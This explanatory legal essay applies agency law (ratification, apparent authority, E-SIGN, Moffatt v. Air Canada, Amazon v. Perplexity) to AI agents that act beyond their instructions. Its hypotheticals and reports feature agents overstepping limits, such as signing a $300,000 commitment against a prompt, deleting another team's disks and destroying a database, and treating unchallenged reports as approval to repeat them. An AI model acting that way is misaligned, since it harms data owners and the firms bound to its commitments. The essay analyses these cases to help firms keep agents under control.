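Lawyers call her later approval ratification. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, she can ratify the contract by saying she accepts it, or by conduct that reasonably implies she does, such as using the discount for months after learning how the firm got it. The law then generally treats the act as though she had authorised it from the start.

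Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. If the evening list contains only "obtained 40 per cent discount" and the director replies "well done", she hasn't accepted a three-year debt she knows nothing about. This protection is limited, because a court may find that she accepted the risk if she knew she lacked the facts and approved anyway.

She also has to accept the whole act or none of it. She can't keep the lower prices and reject the promise to spend $300,000, because the provider offered one in return for the other. And she may be too late to accept it, for example if the provider has already withdrawn from the deal, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the provider to it would be unfair.

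The person who ratifies an act must also be someone who could have authorised it. If the agent deleted another team's disk, the cloud team can't ratify the deletion, however much money it saved, because that decision belongs to the other team's manager.

A principal may reluctantly ratify a contract because withdrawing would cost more than keeping it. Under the Restatement, such a ratification doesn't excuse a human agent who caused the problem. An AI agent can't owe the firm anything, but the firm may have a claim against the company that supplied it. The director should state in writing that accepting the contract doesn't waive that claim.

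These rules apply only loosely to software, because American law treats a program as its user's instrument. The provider may therefore argue that the agent's click was the firm's own act and needed no ratification. Inside the firm, the rules are still a sensible procedure for approving an action after the fact, since they require someone with the right authority to read the whole contract first.

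### What the other side can see

The provider may be able to hold the firm to the contract through apparent authority, whatever the director decides. An agent has apparent authority to bind a principal when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The old ultra vires rule made a company's unauthorised contract void and left the outsider with the loss. Apparent authority generally puts the risk on the principal, who chose the agent and could have told the outsider about the limits on the agent's authority.

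In an example from the law firm FBT Gibbons, an office manager tells an AI agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The usual brand is unavailable, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The manager calls the purchase unauthorised. But the merchant has received a valid payment and delivered the toner, and it never saw the instruction to reorder the "usual" toner.

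The cloud provider is in a similar position. The firm's prompt tells the agent not to sign contracts, but the provider can't read the prompt. It can see only that the acceptance came through an administrator's login, which the firm issued with permission to buy commitments. A court might find it reasonable to believe that whoever used the login could sign. Or it might think that a provider should be suspicious when an automated login promises $300,000 in the middle of the night. To avoid this uncertainty, the firm can remove the purchasing permission from the login and notify the provider in writing that only the finance director may accept commitments. A provider that has read this notice would struggle to claim it believed the agent could accept them.

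An agent can't create apparent authority by its own assertions. If it emails a supplier that it may sign for up to a million dollars, the supplier's belief in that claim must still rest on something from the firm. FBT Gibbons notes a complication when a shopping platform stands between the user and the merchant, as it often does. The merchant sees an order from an agent the platform recognises, and most of the reassuring signals come from the platform. It is unclear how many of those signals a court would trace back to the user.

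Under US electronic-transactions law, the firm can't avoid a contract merely because software clicked the button. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets two parties' programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because a program helped to make it, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". General law determines whether the click counts as the firm's when the software exceeded its instructions.

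The uniform act lets an individual cancel some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 on a site that offers no chance to correct the number. The individual must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the order. Because the rule covers people's mistakes in using another party's program, it does little for a firm whose own program bought the wrong thing.

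### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company's real policy may count for little against what its software told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't grant the fare after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

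Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) still cites the decision as authority on a company's responsibility for its automated agents.

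The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had power to change the fare rules. A small-claims ruling also doesn't bind other courts. But Air Canada lost even though it had published the correct policy where Moffatt could have found it. A company that limits its chatbot's authority only in a hidden prompt would have a weaker defence.

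### When the platform objects

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user had agreed to the agent's actions but Amazon had not. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

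Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court let Facebook revoke a third party's access even though users had willingly given that third party their passwords. On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the reasoning was that Amazon hadn't authorised the access and its users' permission made no difference.

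The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The court reached this view although the assistant depends on Perplexity at each step. In the court's description, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

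The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the two computer laws, on the facts then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might bring its claims against them if they are the ones accessing Amazon.

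Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw), but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. Because the judges tied their ruling closely to the record, Amazon has a way around it if it can prove that the facts are materially different. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store.

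So far, a user's permission has been enough to defeat one kind of claim against the company that made the tool, but it hasn't given the user a right to send an agent where the platform forbids agents. The firm with the cloud bill should check its provider's terms before delegating the work, because the firm holds the account and would probably be the one in breach.

### Who bears the loss

An AI agent can't pay for the damage it does. The loss stays with whoever suffered it or with the firm that used the agent, unless a contract or a court shifts it to someone else.

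A firm will find it hard to defend itself by calling its agent unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions mean a business ought to foresee this kind of harm. They read negligence law as requiring a person to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. On that view, PocketOS's customers would need to show that an agent with access to a powerful credential might destroy something and that a reasonable company would have taken precautions, even if no one could have predicted the agent's search for a domain token. Blycha and colleagues call it a live question whether the law should go further and hold deployers liable without fault.

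The firm may have a claim against its suppliers, but the law is unsettled. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI tools to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. They also describe a suit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. Neither case settles what a supplier owes a customer whose AI agent deletes a disk. The supply contract will often matter more, and a firm should read the contract's limits on liability before the agent starts.

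FBT Gibbons notes that card companies' and merchants' systems look for stolen credentials and hijacked accounts. The toner buyer's complaint is that a genuine agent, using a genuine account, exceeded its authority, and the usual payment dispute forms have no obvious place for that. FBT Gibbons expects that when nobody can reconstruct how an instruction led to a purchase, the loss may fall on the party best placed to have kept the records. The buyer should therefore save the prompt, the grant, the log and the token's settings as they stood at the time of the purchase, before anyone corrects them.

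### What the next session will make of silence

Suppose the cloud agent deletes a disk that belongs to the data team and reports the deletion on Wednesday's evening list. Nobody replies. The following Monday, it finds four more of the data team's disks.

In agency law, a principal's silence can count as consent if a reasonable principal who objected would have spoken up. The firm had the list for five days and didn't complain, so a human agent could fairly argue that it didn't mind. Under the AI agent's written grant, no answer means no permission, but that sentence is about requests, and the agent could read it as not applying to acts it has already reported. The firm should add another sentence: "Our silence about something you have done does not approve it or allow you to repeat it."

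If nobody objects when an AI agent exceeds its authority, the agent may later take that silence as approval. The model doesn't remember the earlier session, but text from it may survive in a session summary, a memory file or a script the agent saved. A note such as "deleted unattached disks, no problems reported" looks like an established practice to an agent that reads it later. If an engineer quietly restores the disk and doesn't correct the note, the only surviving record suggests that the deletion was fine. Undoing an overreach therefore includes correcting the notes, deleting the script and removing any "don't ask again" rule that let the command through.

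Approvals can spread too, as when Anthropic's classifier treated consent to one action as consent to a similar one. The firm's record of each decision should therefore state how far the decision extends. Three entries might look like this:

| | Refusal | One-time approval | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Deleting the data team's disks | Deleting the disk "reports-old" | The spending commitment signed on 9 June |
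| **Decided by** | Data team's manager, 8 June | Data team's manager, 10 June | Finance director, 11 June, after reading the contract |
| **Reason** | Some hold the only copy of customer records | The team has copied its contents | Cancelling would cost more than keeping it |
| **Extent** | All the team's disks, and any setting that would cause their deletion | This disk only, by 12 June | This contract only |
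| **Next time** | Don't delete; the manager will say if this changes | Ask again | Ask first; clause 4(e) still applies |

The reason, like the Monday deadline for the weekend report, helps the agent avoid causing the same harm in other ways. The last row keeps the agent from treating a decision about one act as a policy. This row matters most for the ratification, because an agent that reads only that the director accepted the contract could conclude that she approves of it signing things in general.

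These entries belong in the project file that both the agent and its checker read. Where possible, the firm should also enforce them through access controls. It can remove the login's permissions over the data team's disks to enforce the refusal, and issue a credential that works on one disk and expires on 12 June to enforce the one-time approval.

What else the firm should change depends on why the agent went wrong. If a careful engineer with the same information might have done the same thing, the grant's wording was at fault and the firm should rewrite it. If the agent crossed a limit that was already clear, the firm should take away the access, as it would after a failed test. PocketOS already had written rules against destructive commands. It needed a token that couldn't delete a database, and it needed to search its files for any other tokens.
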